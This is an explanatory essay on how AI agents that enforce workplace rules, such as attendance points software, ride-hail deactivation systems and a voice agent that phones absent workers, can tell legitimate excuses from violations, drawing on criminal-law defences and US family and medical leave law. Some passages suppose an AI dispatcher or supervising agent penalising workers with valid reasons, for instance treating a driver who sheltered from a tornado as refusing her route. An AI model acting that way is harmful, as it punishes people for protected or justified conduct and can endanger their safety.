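# How AI agents supervising people should recognize legitimate excuses for rule violations

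## What happens when software enforces a rule on a person

Employers have long used software to record when people arrive at work and leave. Many now also let it act on those records. When a record doesn't match a rule, the program adds a penalty point, sends a warning, locks an account or recommends dismissal. A *supervising agent* is an AI system that applies rules to people in this way and can record, warn, penalize or recommend a penalty. Simple attendance programs hardly count as AI, but they do much of the same job.

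A *deviation* is any conduct that does not match the wording of a rule, whether or not the person did anything wrong. Often the person did not. For example, people miss work for reasons that almost any manager would accept. A human supervisor tends to learn the reason from a phone call or a colleague's remark, but a program has it only if someone built a way to enter it.

Take a warehouse worker who is due at 6 a.m., does not arrive and sends no message. Here are five versions of that morning:

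- The worker is in hospital.
- A flood has closed the road to the warehouse.
- The worker has walked out with colleagues over the heat in the building.
- The worker overslept.
- The worker overslept, and later claims to have been ill.

At ten past six, the attendance record shows the same thing in all five cases: a scheduled shift, no clock-in and no call. Few people would treat the patient and the liar alike, and the walkout raises a legal question that has little to do with sympathy. But the record contains none of the facts that distinguish the five cases, so somebody has to supply them.

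### Five steps, and where the reason gets lost

To enforce a rule on a person, someone or something must detect a deviation, attribute it to that person, hear the reason, judge it and impose a consequence. A good excuse can be raised or lost at any of these steps.

Software detects an attendance violation by comparing two records. Unifocus' *Attendance Points and Events*, a guide to one workforce program, describes checking scheduled shifts against hours worked. Under the no-show rule in Oracle's *Attendance Tracking Introduction*, a violation arises when a scheduled day has neither a time entry nor an absence entry. A worker who came in but did not clock in therefore looks the same in the data as one who did not come in. Duke Health's *Leader Guide*, written for managers at an American hospital group, does not count a missed badge swipe as an attendance problem. Detection is also the easiest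 stage at which to account for an excuse, since a worker who booked the day off beforehand creates no deviation.

A missed shift seems easy to attribute because the shift has a worker's name on it, but other violations are harder. Gregory Hardin, an Uber driver, logged in from a new iPhone and lost his account two weeks later. He said in POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) that the company had flagged a login from another device. An unfamiliar phone may mean that a stranger is using the account or that the driver bought a phone. The walkout poses the opposite attribution problem. The most important fact is that a dozen people stayed out together, but attendance software splits it across a dozen separate records.

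A worker can give a reason only if someone asks for it or there is somewhere to send it. The worker in hospital cannot answer at ten past six and may not be able to for days. The worker also has two things to explain, the absence and the failure to call, and one excuse may not cover both. A flooded road explains the absence but not the missing call, unless the flood also took out the phone network.

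To judge an excuse, a system has to decide whether the reason is true and, if so, whether it is good enough. A worker who admits to oversleeping fails only the second test, while one who invents an illness gives a reason that might well be good enough if it were true. A system can handle one of these questions well and the other very badly.

In principle the consequence comes after the hearing, but it often comes first, and an accepted excuse can then reverse it only to varying degrees. In Oracle's program, correcting a time card can remove the points for a violation, but the program goes on tracking the violation. A driver whose account reopens after three weeks has still lost the fares from that time.

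### Three kinds of system

**Points software** automates the first two steps and the last. An administrator sets the rules once, and the program applies them on a schedule. Oracle supplies templates for four deviations: arriving late, leaving early, unplanned absence and no-show. A scheduled job searches the time records, assigns the points and sends notices. The manager can "acknowledge" the violation or "excuse" it. The worker gets an informational notice with the rule, the date and the number of points. Oracle's example of a violation to excuse is a late arrival that the worker and manager had agreed on in advance, so the manager already knows the reason. If the manager doesn't know the reason, the worker has to find the manager and explain it.

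A system's default can turn permitted conduct into a recorded violation. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, lets staff arrive up to ten minutes late twice a month if they make up the time at the end of the shift. Its system adds a point for the late clock-in anyway, and a timekeeper or manager has to subtract it by hand. If they forget, the permitted lateness still counts as a violation.

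**Platforms that suspend accounts** are the second kind. Ride-hailing and delivery companies penalize people by cutting off their access to the app, which they call deactivation. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) describes a process that would cover all five steps. Uber tells drivers about a report against them "whenever possible", and they can respond with their own account, photos or recordings. Low ratings for things outside the driver's control do not count. Uber pays for a third-party drug test when a driver disputes a claim of impairment, and a person evaluates every appeal.

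*The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had lost access to an app at least once. Nearly half of them said the platform had eventually cleared them. Most of the 40 had received no explanation or a poor one, and appeals generally went through the app or to call-centre staff with little power to reverse a decision. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the sample was not random, and the survey predates Uber's newer procedures.

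City records from Chicago appear to point the other way. Of more than 30,000 ride-hailing drivers deactivated there between January 2019 and July 2026, about 3.5% got their accounts back, according to data that POWER Orlando published. This figure and Human Rights Watch's figure of nearly half are probably both right, because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted temporary lockouts as deactivations, while Uber uses the word only for permanent loss of access, and the city's data may lean towards permanent cases. The reinstatement rate also doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes, since 3.5% is equally consistent with platforms nearly always being right and with appeals nearly always failing.

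**Language-model agents** are the newest kind. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can ask a worker what happened, take an answer in ordinary words and weigh it against a policy. This makes it possible for the first time to automate the two middle steps, hearing and judging. Some of these agents already have broad responsibilities. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reported that an AI manager at a San Francisco shop recommended dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

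The staffing company Job&Talent sells a voice agent named Sara, which phones any worker who has not clocked in within ten minutes of a shift's start. According to Job&Talent's *When a worker doesn't clock in, Sara takes action*, the agent asks predefined questions, records the reason and reports to the supervisor's app, where absences carry labels such as "Reason given", "Unreachable" or "Justified". Watson's *How Sara boosted attendance by 35.7% in just 5 weeks* reports that the company deployed Sara in 2025 at 400 logistics sites in Spain with more than 6,500 workers. Attendance rose from 86% to 91%, an increase of about 6%; the 35.7% in the title is the fall in absence, from 14% to 9%. These are the seller's own before-and-after figures, and they measure how many people turned up, not whether the right absences were labelled "Justified".

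If the warehouse worker is in hospital when such a call comes at ten past six, nobody picks up and the label is "Unreachable". If the worker overslept, the call wakes them, and they have a few seconds to choose between telling the truth and claiming a stomach bug. If the agent takes answers at face value, the worker who lies gets the best label. Asking for the reason is clearly better than never asking, but it favors workers who are awake and think quickly, and the label then looks like a finding when it may only record what the worker said.

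### The arithmetic of points

Points systems have the most exact rules of the three kinds, so they are the easiest to examine. Most of them implement a *no-fault attendance policy*, which gives workers points for each absence or late arrival, whatever the reason. "No-fault" means that nobody inquires into fault. Workers receive penalties at set point totals and can lose their jobs.

Ballentine, Slopen and colleagues (2026), in *The prevalence and consequences of punitive time and attendance policies*, found that more than two in five hourly workers at large American service firms work under attendance points systems. Their survey covered 4,209 people. An earlier conference summary with the same title (Slopen, Ballentine and colleagues, 2026) breaks that group down: about three in five had no points, one in five had points but no consequences so far, and one in five had suffered consequences.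 The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads, which makes the shares approximate, but report that their sample matches better sources.

SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, publishes a sample attendance policy that any employer can copy. An employee gets 1 point for arriving up to 15 minutes late and 3 points for arriving between 15 minutes and two hours late. Anything later counts as an absence and adds 5 points. An employee who reaches 10 points within 12 months gets a verbal warning, followed by a written warning at 15 and dismissal at 20.

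At 3 points per late arrival, the fourth brings a verbal warning, the fifth a written warning, and the seventh dismissal, with a total of 21 points. A worker who is twenty minutes late once every eight weeks, but otherwise has a perfect record, would be dismissed within a year. It would take 20 shorter late arrivals or four absences to reach the same result.

Target's system, which took effect in September 2026, penalizes lateness far less. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Target is starting to track employees' unexcused lateness and absences* that workers get a quarter of a point for arriving more than eight minutes late, one point for missing a shift without a manager's approval, and three for missing it without telling anyone. Three points lead to a talk with the supervisor, five can lead to counselling, and twelve mean dismissal. Each point expires after 365 days. The worker who is late every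 eight weeks would collect fewer than two points in a year, too few to lead to a talk with the supervisor.

Duke Health counts lateness as half an "occurrence" and dismisses employees who reach eight occurrences. Under the University of Richmond's *Attendance/Point System Rollout Overview*, the dining service gives one point for lateness and dismisses employees who reach 14, but its points expire after six months.

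| Policy | 20 minutes late | Missed shift, no notice | Dismissal | Late arrivals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM sample | 3 | 5 | 20 in 12 months | 7 |
| Target | ¼ | 3 | 12 in 365 days | 48 |
| Duke Health | ½ | 2 | 8 in 12 months | 16 |
| University of Richmond dining | 1 | 10 | 14 in 6 months | 14 |

The four policies differ almost sevenfold on lateness, but three of them give the same weight to a missed shift without notice, like the warehouse worker's. It uses up a quarter of the allowance at Target, at Duke Health and under the SHRM sample policy, and more than two thirds at Richmond. Under the SHRM sample, a third failure to give notice also means dismissal, regardless of points. New staff at Duke Health face dismissal at three occurrences, so after one missed shift without notice they would be one absence away from it.

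These amounts depend mostly on whether the worker gave notice, and none depends on which of the five versions is true. Under the SHRM sample, an absence is "unauthorized" when the worker has not properly told the department, so a worker who phones in with a poor reason can fare better than one who has an excellent reason but no phone. For hard cases, SHRM requires notice only "whenever possible", and Richmond accepts it in an emergency as soon as is reasonably practicable. But someone still has to decide what was possible, and the points schedules don't cover that decision.

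Richmond's dining staff can get attendance points for missing work with flu, even when they receive sick pay. The university's explanation is that "Sick leave protects pay, while attendance points track reliability." Managers can recommend an exception, which senior leaders must approve, and absences covered by the federal Family and Medical Leave Act do not count. Otherwise, the remedy is to wait six months. Staff had told the university that they were afraid to call in sick and that many of them wanted the points system abolished. They had also complained that managers applied the old rules inconsistently, and the university kept the points largely for consistency.

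### Two errors and who pays for them

A supervising agent that decides on excuses can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful refusal* penalizes a person whose excuse was valid, such as a hospital patient who is given penalty points. A *wrongful grant* excuses a person whose excuse was false or insufficient, such as someone who invented an illness.

A worker whose valid excuse is refused gets points and may later lose wages. People with the most valid excuses are the most exposed. Ballentine and colleagues found that points systems disproportionately penalize workers in poor health. In the Institute for Research on Poverty interview *Kess Ballentine and Meredith Slopen on the Impact of Points-Based Attendance Policies* (2026), Slopen recalled an earlier report on pregnant workers who got points for prenatal appointments. Bystanders can be harmed too. *Points-Based Attendance Systems Associated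 With Presenteeism Despite Paid Sick Leave Protections* studied service workers at 63 large firms and found that the share who worked while sick was 18.9 percentage points higher under points systems. Other differences between employers may explain part of this association, but it held even for workers who had no points yet, which suggests that expecting a refusal is enough to make a sick person come in and handle food.

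Wrongly granting an excuse hurts the employer and the colleagues who cover the shift. Richmond's managers acknowledge that callouts are fairly rare, but write that together with unfilled jobs they weigh heavily on everyone else. On a ride-hailing platform, a passenger can be harmed if the company believes a driver who really was drunk. That risk is a reason to tolerate more wrongful refusals there than in a warehouse, or at least to suspend the driver first and investigate quickly, but it is little reason to be strict about a new phone.

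A strict no-fault policy never accepts an invalid excuse, but it refuses every valid one that the law does not force it to accept. An agent that believes every story refuses no valid excuses but accepts all the invalid ones. Any policy in between will make both errors, and the employer will have trouble counting them, since a wrongful refusal leaves the same entry in the file as a deserved penalty. Appeals reveal some of the wrongful refusals, but nobody appeals against being excused, so a company that judges its system by overturned appeals has to guess how often it accepts invalid excuses.

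## Kinds of defence: excuse, justification, exemption and leniency

A supervising agent's refusal to excuse a worker is wrongful only if the worker had a good defence, so counting the agent's errors requires first deciding what a good defence is. Criminal law is useful here because lawyers have spent centuries working out, over real cases, when it is fair to hold a broken rule against someone. Their categories fit a missed shift fairly well, but they do not bind employers. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason, even a bad one, that no statute or contract forbids.

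### Four answers to the same accusation

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew the basic distinction between justifications and excuses. Someone accused of doing something bad or unwelcome offers a *justification* when they admit the act but argue that it was right, sensible or at least permissible in the circumstances. They offer an *excuse*, in the narrow sense, when they concede that it was not a good thing to do but argue that it would be unfair to blame them, because they slipped, someone pushed them, or they thought they were doing something else. In Austin's example, a man who dropped a tea tray to prevent an emotional scene has a justification, and a man who dropped it because of a wasp has an excuse.

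In ordinary speech, "excuse" covers both justifications and excuses in the narrow sense. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, describes a student who misses class because he is ill in bed. People call the illness his excuse, but it is a justification unless it has incapacitated him completely, because students may miss class when they are ill. A person with an excuse in the narrow sense had conclusive reason to act differently, but nobody could reasonably have expected them to.

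An *exemption* takes effect before either of these. George Fletcher, in *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on criminal law, contrasts killing a fly with killing an attacker in self-defence. Killing the attacker needs a justification because it violates the ban on homicide, while killing the fly violates nothing. An exempt act is like killing the fly. If a statute protects a day of sick leave or a refusal to do dangerous work, the employer may not count it as a violation, so it needs neither justification nor forgiveness. As Duff notes, some philosophers use "exemption" in a different sense, for people who are not responsible agents at all, such as the insane.

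*Leniency* means reducing or waiving a penalty when no defence applies. The worker who stayed up late and overslept has no defence, but a manager can still waive the points because it is a first offence or because the worker has ten good years behind them. Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, likewise separates excusing someone from forgiving or pardoning them. Criminal courts keep a short, strict list of defences but consider almost anything when sentencing, according to John Gardner's *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*. A worker who is shown leniency in March has no right to it in June. A colleague who gets points on identical facts may well have a complaint, but it is about unequal treatment.

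| | Example | Record afterwards | May colleagues do the same? | Must the employer honour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The worker is on legally protected leave | No violation | Yes, if the statute covers them | Yes, by law |
| Justification | A flood makes the drive dangerous | Permitted absence | Yes, in the same circumstances | In fairness, or under its own policy |
| Excuse | A new medicine unexpectedly made the worker sleep through the alarm | Unwanted absence, no blame | No | In fairness, or under its own policy |
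| Leniency | The worker stayed up late and overslept | Violation, with a reduced or waived penalty | No | No |

Fletcher sets out three questions for a criminal court to ask in order: did the act violate a rule, was the violation unjustified, and is the person accountable for it? A "no" to any of them ends the inquiry, so leniency is considered only if all three answers are "yes". A supervising agent should follow the same order. A manager who "lets it go this time" when the worker was on protected leave is treating a right as a favour, and has probably left a violation in the worker's file.

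### What the label changes

In a criminal court, a justification and an excuse both lead to an acquittal, but other people can draw different conclusions from them. Fletcher's *Excuse*, a companion entry, describes justifications as universal and excuses as personal. If the flood makes the drive too dangerous for one worker, it does so for everybody who uses that road, so a supervising agent that accepts this reason can warn the next shift before they set out. The worker who reacted badly to a new medicine has an equally good defence, but it gives the agent no reason to warn anyone else.

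An excuse based on ignorance can also stop applying once the person knows better. Fletcher points out that someone a court excuses for not knowing the law would plainly be guilty if they left the courthouse and did the same thing again. Similarly, a worker who takes the medicine again the following night, now knowing what it does, cannot use the same excuse.

Whether an act is justified or merely excused matters most while it is still going on. Fletcher discusses prisoners who escape because other inmates have threatened them with violence, a defence that some American courts began to accept in 1974. If the escape is justified, the guards have no right to stop it. If it is merely excused, they may stop it, although a court should not punish the prisoner for trying. An AI dispatcher is in the guards' position when a driver reports that she is pulling over in a storm. If she has a justification,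 the dispatcher should not tell her to drive on, so it needs to consider her reasons before it replies rather than waiting until it assigns points.

Gardner adds a reason unrelated to outcomes: people want others to see them as reasonable. Someone who killed an abusive partner may prefer to plead provocation, even if a defence of mental illness would be more likely to succeed. In a much less serious case, a driver who turned back at a flooded underpass did the right thing and may resent a record that the violation was merely forgiven.

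The reason for accepting excuses is less obvious, because the act was still unwanted. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought it pointless to punish people whom threats could not have deterred. H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, replied that punishing them could still deter others. Penalty points will not get an employee in hospital to work, but they may stop a colleague from inventing an illness, so an employer who cares only about attendance has a reason to give points to both. Hart conceded that excuses probably weaken the threat of punishment, because people can fake them. He still defended them because they protect the individual against everyone else's interest in deterrence. He held that the guilty are people who had the normal capacities to obey and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities" (quoted in Gardner 2008, *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and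 Responsibility*).

Hart also argues that excuses help people plan. If penalties depend on choices, people can find out the penalty for an act in advance and decide whether to do it, but they lose much of that control if accidents are penalized too. A no-fault points schedule makes it harder for workers to foresee their own totals, even though it publishes the points for every absence, because they cannot predict events such as a burst appendix.

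Gardner objects that Hart explains only why it is wrong to punish people who are not at fault, not why fault is a reason to punish. This gap is serious in a theory of criminal punishment but matters much less in a workplace, where it is enough to say that an employer may, but need not, penalize a worker who has no defence.

Hart's two labels also require different evidence. Pomona College's course notes on Hart explain that a justification shows that the act served the purpose of the law, whereas an excuse shows that this person had special difficulty obeying it. A supervising agent therefore needs to know what the rule is for when it tests a justification, and about the worker when it tests an excuse.

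### The general defences

CALI's *Affirmative Defenses*, a chapter of an open American casebook, warns that these defences do not often succeed in criminal cases. Many of the charges are grave, so courts set a high bar. Austin noticed that everyday excuses also depend on how serious the harm is, since people accept inadvertence from someone who trod on a snail but not from someone who trod on a baby. An employer can borrow the structure of the legal defences and still set a much lower bar for minor violations, such as forgetting to clock in, than for dangerous ones, such as leaving a gas valve open.

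The most convenient definitions are in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many states have partly adopted. Section 3.02 covers **necessity**, or the choice of evils. The defendant must have believed that the conduct was necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else, and that harm must be greater than the harm that the law they are charged under is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law already has a specific rule for the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. A defendant who was reckless or negligent in causing the emergency, or in judging what it required, loses the defence against charges that require only recklessness or negligence. Fletcher's example is a person who takes a neighbour's car without permission because it is the fastest way to get a sick child to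 hospital.

Breaking a rule is not necessary if a lawful alternative would have worked. A supervising agent would have to ask whether the worker could have taken another route or a later bus, or swapped shifts with a willing colleague. It would also have to compare harms. A real risk of drowning easily outweighs the late parcels and extra work for colleagues caused by a missed warehouse shift. The comparison is harder if the absent worker is the only nurse on a night ward. If the employer already has a severe-weather policy, the agent should apply it rather than weigh the harms afresh.

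The Code does not expressly require the danger to be imminent, but many courts do. Fletcher defends the requirement with the example of someone who blows up the Alaska pipeline to protect the environment. He argues that even if the act did more good than harm, legislatures had time to decide the matter, and a private citizen should not overrule them. At work, imminence matters mainly because it shows whether there was time to ask someone. A worker who expects trouble next Thursday can request the day off, but one who reaches the water at 5:30 a.m. has to decide alone.

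**Duress**, in section 2.09, requires the use or threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation would have been unable to resist. The defence fails if the defendant recklessly got into a situation where such coercion was likely. A worker whose violent partner will not let them leave the house has this excuse. A threat of dismissal does not count, because dismissal is not unlawful force, so a van driver who speeds to meet a delivery target has no defence of duress in court. But if the employer's own software set an impossible target, the employer is in a poor position to penalize the speeding. A supervising agent should ask who applied the pressure, and it must be able to recognize when it did so itself.

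English and American courts accept threats from people as a defence far more readily than pressure from nature, such as starvation. The German criminal code covers both in one provision. Fletcher finds it difficult to distinguish the two in principle, and there is no reason to design an attendance system that treats them differently.

**Involuntary conduct** comes under section 2.01. Criminal liability requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary. A missed shift is a failure to act, so the test is whether the worker was physically able to come in, or at least to call. This test has trouble distinguishing a patient under anaesthetic at 6 a.m. from a worker who has overslept, because both are unconscious.

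Courts deal with such cases by looking at what the person did earlier. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and chose to drive. Similarly, the worker who overslept could have set a second alarm, while the patient with appendicitis could not have put it off. A supervising agent should therefore look for the last moment when the worker could have done something about the absence, and ask what the worker knew then.

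Austin distinguishes mistake from accident with an example of two donkeys in a field. If a man shoots his neighbour's donkey because he took it for his own, he did it by mistake, but if he aimed at his own and the animals moved as he fired, it was an accident. A worker who misreads the rota makes a mistake, so the agent should ask whether the rota was easy to misread. If a worker's bus breaks down, that is an accident, and the agent should ask whether a sensible person would have allowed for it.

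Under section 2.04 of the Code, a mistake is a defence if it rules out the intention, knowledge or carelessness that the offence requires. Courts are much harder on people who did not know the rule. But in *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because the government had not given her sufficient notice of the duty. The Code also protects people who rely on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong. Both ideas apply directly to workplace rules. If an employer moves absence reporting to a new app without telling the night shift, or a scheduling assistant wrongly tells a worker that they have Friday off, the employer is at fault for the worker's ignorance.

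**Impossibility** is a defence in contract law. American courts release a party from a promise when an event makes it impracticable to perform, if the party was not at fault and both sides had assumed the event would not happen. Many contracts also contain a *force majeure* clause, which lists events such as floods and wars and usually requires prompt notice.

The United Nations convention on international sales of goods (1980) has a particularly good rule on notice. A seller who cannot deliver because of an unforeseeable obstacle beyond their control owes no damages for the failure. A seller who does not tell the buyer within a reasonable time owes damages for the loss caused by the lack of notice, but still not for the failure to deliver. The protection lasts only as long as the obstacle. The convention does not apply to employment, but it would be a sensible model for attendance rules,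 which tend to treat an absence and a missing call as one grave offence. On this model, if a closed road reopens at nine, a worker is excused for the hours before nine and the time it takes to drive in. A worker who could have called but didn't would be responsible only for the trouble caused by not calling.

### Three hard cases

In 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four people in an open boat. After almost three weeks with very little food, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already ill, and the survivors ate him. A passing ship rescued them four days later.

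Dudley and Stephens had a better case for necessity than one might expect, because death was close, no help was in sight, and killing one person could save three. The court still convicted them of murder. One of its main worries was that the people who judged the killing necessary also stood to gain from it. Designers of supervising agents should share a milder form of that worry, since a worker who claims an emergency usually benefits from the claim. At work, though, the agent should respond by checking the facts. Refusing the defence outright makes more sense when an error could kill someone.

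The killing can also be seen as wrong but excused. Fletcher says that German courts would have considered an excuse. The English court accepted neither defence, sentenced the men to death and left mercy to the Crown, which reduced the sentence to six months in prison. A strict attendance policy also substitutes leniency for a defence if managers quietly remove the points afterwards. The outcome may be humane, but the worker can't rely on it.

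In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a shipowner had to pay for damage even though the captain was not at fault. The steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a violent storm. The crew could not get a tug, so they kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind and waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had shown good judgment, but it still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense.

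A worker whom the flood stopped should get no attendance points, because points express blame. Whether the employer must pay for the missed hours is a separate question about who bears the cost, and a contract or statute may settle it either way. *Vincent* gives an employer little support for charging the worker anything more, such as the cost of late parcels, because the shipowner in that case had used someone else's property to save its own, which a worker who stays out of floodwater has not done.

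On December 10, 2021, a tornado hit an Amazon delivery station in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six people. Bloomberg later reported on text messages between a driver who was out delivering that evening and a human dispatcher for an Amazon contractor. The driver had heard tornado sirens and wanted to return for shelter. The dispatcher reportedly told her to keep driving, and later told her that returning with her packages would count as refusing her route and would cost her the job. Amazon said afterwards that the dispatcher should have told her to take shelter as soon as she mentioned the sirens, and should never have threatened her job.

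The driver easily meets most of the elements of necessity. Sirens are strong evidence of imminent danger, the harm her return would cause was late parcels, she had not caused the emergency, and she gave notice before she acted. Her case is weaker on whether she had a safer alternative. The dispatcher told her that it was safest to stay where she was, and a solid building nearby might have been better than either the van or the long drive back. The station turned out to be a terrible place to shelter. But she had to decide based on what she knew at the time, and nobody had offered her a better place to go. The dispatcher had good reason to discuss where she should shelter, but not to treat her return as misconduct.

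An AI dispatcher would repeat the error if it simply treated every van that comes back early with packages on board as having refused its route. According to Amazon, the correct practice already existed and the dispatcher failed to follow it. A company that automates the job has to put the exception into the same system as the rule, so that a report of sirens suspends the delivery schedule before any driver has to break it.

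### The flooded road, with and without a warning

Suppose the river covers the road to the warehouse at 4 a.m. Two workers reach the barrier at 5:30 and go home without calling. The county had issued a flood warning the previous afternoon, but one worker never received it, and the other read it and did nothing.

| Question | Worker who got no warning | Worker who ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
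| Was the danger imminent? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a safe, permitted alternative? | No | Not at 5:30, but perhaps the evening before |
| Was the harm avoided greater than the harm caused? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the worker help to cause the emergency? | No | Not the flood, but perhaps the lack of options |
| Did the worker give notice when they could? | No, if the phone worked at 5:30 | No, and could have done so the day before |

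Fletcher's general principle is that someone on hunger strike can hardly claim starvation as an excuse for stealing. Applying it bluntly here, so that the worker who ignored the warning loses the defence, has an absurd result. At 5:30 both workers were right to turn back, but the careless one could then avoid the full penalty for a no-show only by driving into the water. The fault lies in what that worker did the evening before, and a supervising agent should judge that separately.

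How serious the fault is depends on the warning and on the worker's options. People learn much more from a text message that names the road and the hour than from a notice that flooding is possible somewhere in the county. Someone with a friend on the dry side of the river could have slept there, or asked for a later shift. A single parent with two small children may have had no way to get to work whatever the warning said, so the warning would make no difference to how the absence is judged. It would still matter for the missing call, since anyone who read it could have told the manager that they might not get in.

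Section 3.02 supports a limited penalty of this kind. Under the Code, a defendant who negligently caused the emergency can still use the defence against charges of deliberate wrongdoing, but not against charges that require no more than negligence. By analogy, an employer could fairly penalize the careless worker for poor planning, but not treat the absence as deliberate.

The workers' failure to call needs its own defence. Unless the flood had also cut off their phones, both could have given half an hour's notice, and the agent should consider how much the manager could have done with it. Austin admired how Finney, an asylum attendant tried in 1874 for scalding a patient to death in a bath, kept his explanations separate. Finney said that he had meant to run clean water, that a colleague's question had distracted him, that he had turned the wrong tap, and that he had asked the patient to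 get out. His lawyer and the judge lumped these explanations together as accident, mistake and inadvertence. The jury acquitted him. A supervising agent should match each reason to the act it explains, as Finney did.

### Does the line between justification and excuse hold?

Suppose a third worker looks at the county's road map at 5:15, sees the road marked as closed and stays at home. The road reopened at five, but nobody has updated the map. Fletcher would call this an excuse. He holds that injuring an innocent person is wrong even if one reasonably believes that person is an attacker, so the belief can only remove the blame. Baron (2005), in *Justifications and excuses*, argues instead that people are justified in acting on a reasonable belief even if it is false. She traces much of the disagreement to whether justification is about the person or about the act considered on its own. Ferzan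 (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, distinguishes objective, subjective and dual views, which make justification depend on the facts, on the person's beliefs, or on both. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, argues that the dispute over facts and beliefs is about what policy the law should adopt, and that analysing the word "justification" cannot settle it.

The worker with the outdated map deserves no points on any of these views. The only practical question is what to tell the other workers, and the supervising agent should tell them that the road is open. It can judge a worker by what that worker had reason to believe and still advise everyone else based on the facts.

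Other cases could be either justifications or excuses. In Gardner's example, a fire engine driver answering a call runs a red light and has a serious crash. The driver may have acted rightly in an emergency or only understandably under pressure. The answer may depend on details such as speed. Austin found the same ambiguity in provocation. A man who says he hit someone because he was insulted may mean that he lost control or that the other person deserved it.

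Chin (2009), in *Unjustified*, argues that the distinction between justification and excuse has no demonstrated use in criminal justice. Any complete defence ends the prosecution. Supporters hope the public will learn from the label whether the conduct was acceptable, but an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution fell just short of proof. Scholars cannot agree on where duress or provocation belongs, so jurors would probably struggle to classify them too. According to *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, the drafters of the Model Penal Code also doubted that they could draw sensible lines and thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefits.

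Chin is persuasive about criminal trials, but part of his argument depends on how trials work. A jury returns a verdict of "not guilty" without giving its reason, and it doesn't deal with the defendant again. A supervising agent can record its reason and will deal with the same worker again. It may also have forty other people about to set out on the same road, so it needs to know whether the first worker's reason applies to them.

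His point about disagreement among experts does apply here. If specialists still dispute how to classify duress, an employer should not let anyone's job depend on whether a program chooses "justified" or "excused". An agent can decide on the penalty by establishing what the danger was, what alternatives the worker had, how far they contributed to the problem and what notice they gave. It needs the label only to decide what to tell other people. The agent does need to classify exemptions correctly, because statutes define them and an employer that misclassifies one may be breaking the law.

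## Absence for illness, disability and family care

The warehouse worker who is in hospital at 6 a.m. has a strong excuse but may not need one under American law. Several statutes exempt absences for illness, disability and family care, so employers are not allowed to count them as violations. These laws cover different workers and conditions, so a supervising agent that checks only whether someone was "really ill" will often get the wrong answer.

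### Who can take family and medical leave

The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 (FMLA) gives workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave in a 12-month period, with a right to return to the same or an equivalent job. They can take it for their own serious health condition, to care for a child, spouse or parent who has one, for the arrival of a child, and for some needs that arise from a relative's military service. When there is a medical need, they can take it a few hours at a time.

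According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28* (2025), workers qualify for leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act if they have been with the employer for at least 12 months and have worked at least 1,250 hours in the past year. The employer must also have 50 or more people on its staff within 75 miles of the worker's site. Someone who works three eight-hour shifts every week of the year works 1,248 hours, two too few to qualify.

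An agent can check all of that against payroll data, but the medical test is harder to check. Any illness that involves an overnight hospital stay counts as a serious health condition. For other illnesses, *The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives several definitions. A one-off illness generally has to incapacitate the worker for more than three full days in a row. The worker must also see a health-care provider in person within the first seven days, and either have a second treatment within 30 days or start a continuing course of treatment.

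A chronic condition such as asthma, diabetes or epilepsy qualifies if it requires treatment visits at least twice a year. The worker can then take a single day off without seeing a doctor that day. The regulations give the example of a worker with asthma whose doctor has advised staying home when the pollen count is high. Severe morning sickness also qualifies without a visit.

The Act therefore usually doesn't cover two days in bed with flu, even with a doctor's note, but it can cover one day at home because of pollen. An agent that judged absences by their length or paperwork would get both cases wrong.

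### Recognizing a protected absence from ordinary words

Workers asking for FMLA leave for the first time do not have to mention the Act. The regulations in eCFR's *Employer notice requirements* require them to give enough information for the employer to tell that it may apply, such as that they are pregnant or spent the night in hospital. Under these regulations, calling in "sick" is not enough by itself, but the employer is expected to find out more informally. The Department of Labor's *Content/Sufficiency of Employee Notice* adds that the worker must answer reasonable questions.

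When a worker needs more leave for a condition and the employer has already approved leave for it, they must refer to that condition or to FMLA leave. They don't necessarily have to repeat the diagnosis, according to MTAS, which advises city governments in Tennessee. "It's my back again" should be enough, as long as the agent can look up the earlier leave.

| Message | Possible protection | What the agent should find out |
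|---|---|---|
| "I'm sick, not coming in" | Impossible to tell | Whether this is an ongoing condition, and how long it may last |
| "Pollen's awful, I can't breathe" | Leave for a chronic condition | Whether the worker is having treatment for it |
| "It's my back again" | Leave the employer has already approved | Whether it is the same condition as before |
| "Dad's dialysis got moved to today" | Leave to care for a parent | How long the worker will be needed |
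| "I'm five months pregnant and can't lift these boxes" | A change of duties | Which tasks are difficult and what would help |

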